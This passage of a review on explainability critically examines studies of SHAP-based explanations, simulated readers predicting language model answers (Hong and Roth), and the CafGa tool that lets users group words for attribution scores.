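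The first experiment is weaker evidence than this summary suggests. Readers had to say whether a forecast was off by less than 5%, by 5–15%, by 15–30% or by more. They were right 41.7% of the time with the SHAP scores and general accuracy statistics, and 39.2% when they also had the sentences. But 29 of the 60 forecasts were in the 5–15% band, so a reader who always chose that band would have been right 48.3% of the time. SHAP scores describe how a forecast came about, not how far off it is, so a faithful description of them was unlikely to help much.

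The sentences did not significantly raise confidence in this experiment either. On a five-point scale, average confidence was 3.33 with the forecast and its inputs alone, 3.81 with the scores and statistics added, and 3.92 with the sentences added as well, so most of the increase came from the scores and statistics.

A language model's confidence rating may also have little to do with how confident a person would feel. But some human evidence supports the general concern, since people in the chess lessons rated empty explanations about the same as informative ones.

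### Which sentences help a simulated reader

Hong and Roth compared the content of different explanations in their simulation test. GPT-5-mini received a model's answer to one question about a Wikipedia passage and predicted the model's answer to another. It did this for each of 1,204 pairs of questions, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one.

A program called MExGen removed parts of the passage to find the sentence and the word that had most influenced the first answer. A template then quoted the sentence, the word or both. In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote this evidence in more fluent English. Hong and Roth also tried having the models give reasons for their own answers, either after answering or step by step before answering.

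The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions. The test was repeated with DeepSeek-R1 as a second simulated reader, but only for Llama, one of the three models.

| Explanation | GPT-5-mini, all three models | GPT-5-mini, Llama | DeepSeek-R1, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most important sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 | +16.9 | +3.9 |
| Sentence and word | +8.1 to +8.9 | +8.9 | +3.9 |
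| Most important word | −1.1 to +0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Fluent rewrite | +1.7 to +2.4 | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Reason given afterwards | +2.8 to +4.5 | +3.2 | +1.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | +18.4 to +24.0 | +24.0 | +17.9 |

Rewriting the quoted sentence to make it more fluent removed most of the benefit of quoting it. In one original sentence, for example, Arthur Woolf invented a method in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The rewritten version included only the patent, so it would not have helped with a question about 1804. Hong and Roth conclude that the information in an explanation matters more than its fluency.

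However, much of that information may have been about the passage rather than the model. The prompts that Hong and Roth print for the simulated reader do not include the passage, so GPT-5-mini had to predict answers about a text it had not seen. Any quoted sentence gave it part of that text, and even a random sentence improved its predictions for Llama by 4.5 points.

The important sentence did much better than a random one, which Hong and Roth take as evidence that the choice of sentence matters. But two questions about a short passage may well concern the same sentence, especially in this collection, where many unanswerable questions are written to resemble answerable ones. The sentence that was important for the first answer could then also contain the second answer. A requester who already has the whole review would not benefit in this way.

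Step-by-step reasoning seems to have helped for similar reasons. Predictions of one model, Qwen, improved by 22.3 points with Qwen's own reasoning and by 21.8 points with the reasoning of another model, Mistral. An explanation of a different model's answer therefore provided nearly all of the benefit.

The two simulated readers also disagreed too often for either to be a reliable stand-in for people. The gain from a quoted sentence was more than four times as large for GPT-5-mini as for DeepSeek-R1. With these explanations, the two made the same prediction in only 29% of cases and agreed in only 40% on whether Llama would answer the second question at all. Hong and Roth leave open how closely such readers resemble people.

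The ranking of the explanations is more trustworthy than the size of the gains, because step-by-step reasoning came first and single words last with both readers. But Hong and Roth also trained a small student model on the explanations and tested it without them. Training on quoted sentences changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Those sentences had helped the simulated readers when they could see them, much as highlights had helped people edit the hotel review in front of them.

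### Letting users group the words

Scores can apply to groups of words, not only to single words or whole sentences. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets users decide which words belong together, then computes SHAP scores for those groups. In "the incredible view at the top made it worth it", a user might keep "made it worth it" as one unit, since none of its words means much alone.

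In their main example, a model advises against a restaurant whose only dish is steak tartare, because the customer doesn't eat raw meat. Scores for whole sentences identified the right part of the text but didn't show whether the model's advice depended on tartare being the only dish. The user therefore grouped phrases such as "signature and only dish" separately, and these received high scores. This grouping gives the requester some of the meaning a written explanation would, while each score still comes from running the model.

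Ten people used the tool to make explanations for five kinds of task, including judging the sentiment of reviews. The four without machine learning experience rated it lower for ease of use than the six with experience (3.0 against 5.0 out of 7), but slightly higher for helping them understand the model (6.3 against 5.8).

Four experts then compared each of ten of these explanations with two automatic ones for the same text, one from MExGen and one from another program. They chose the explanation made by a person 64% of the time, MExGen's 28% and the other program's 8%. Choosing at random would have given each a third. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small, and it did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the model's output.

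Users who choose the groups can also keep changing them until the explanation matches what they already believed. To guard against this, the tool includes an erasure test for the groups. In the restaurant example, regrouping raised the test's measure of faithfulness from 0.77 to 0.96. Boyle and colleagues concede that this check is partly circular, because it removes words just as the scoring does. A more independent test would be to have the user predict the model's advice for a new restaurant and a new customer before seeing it.
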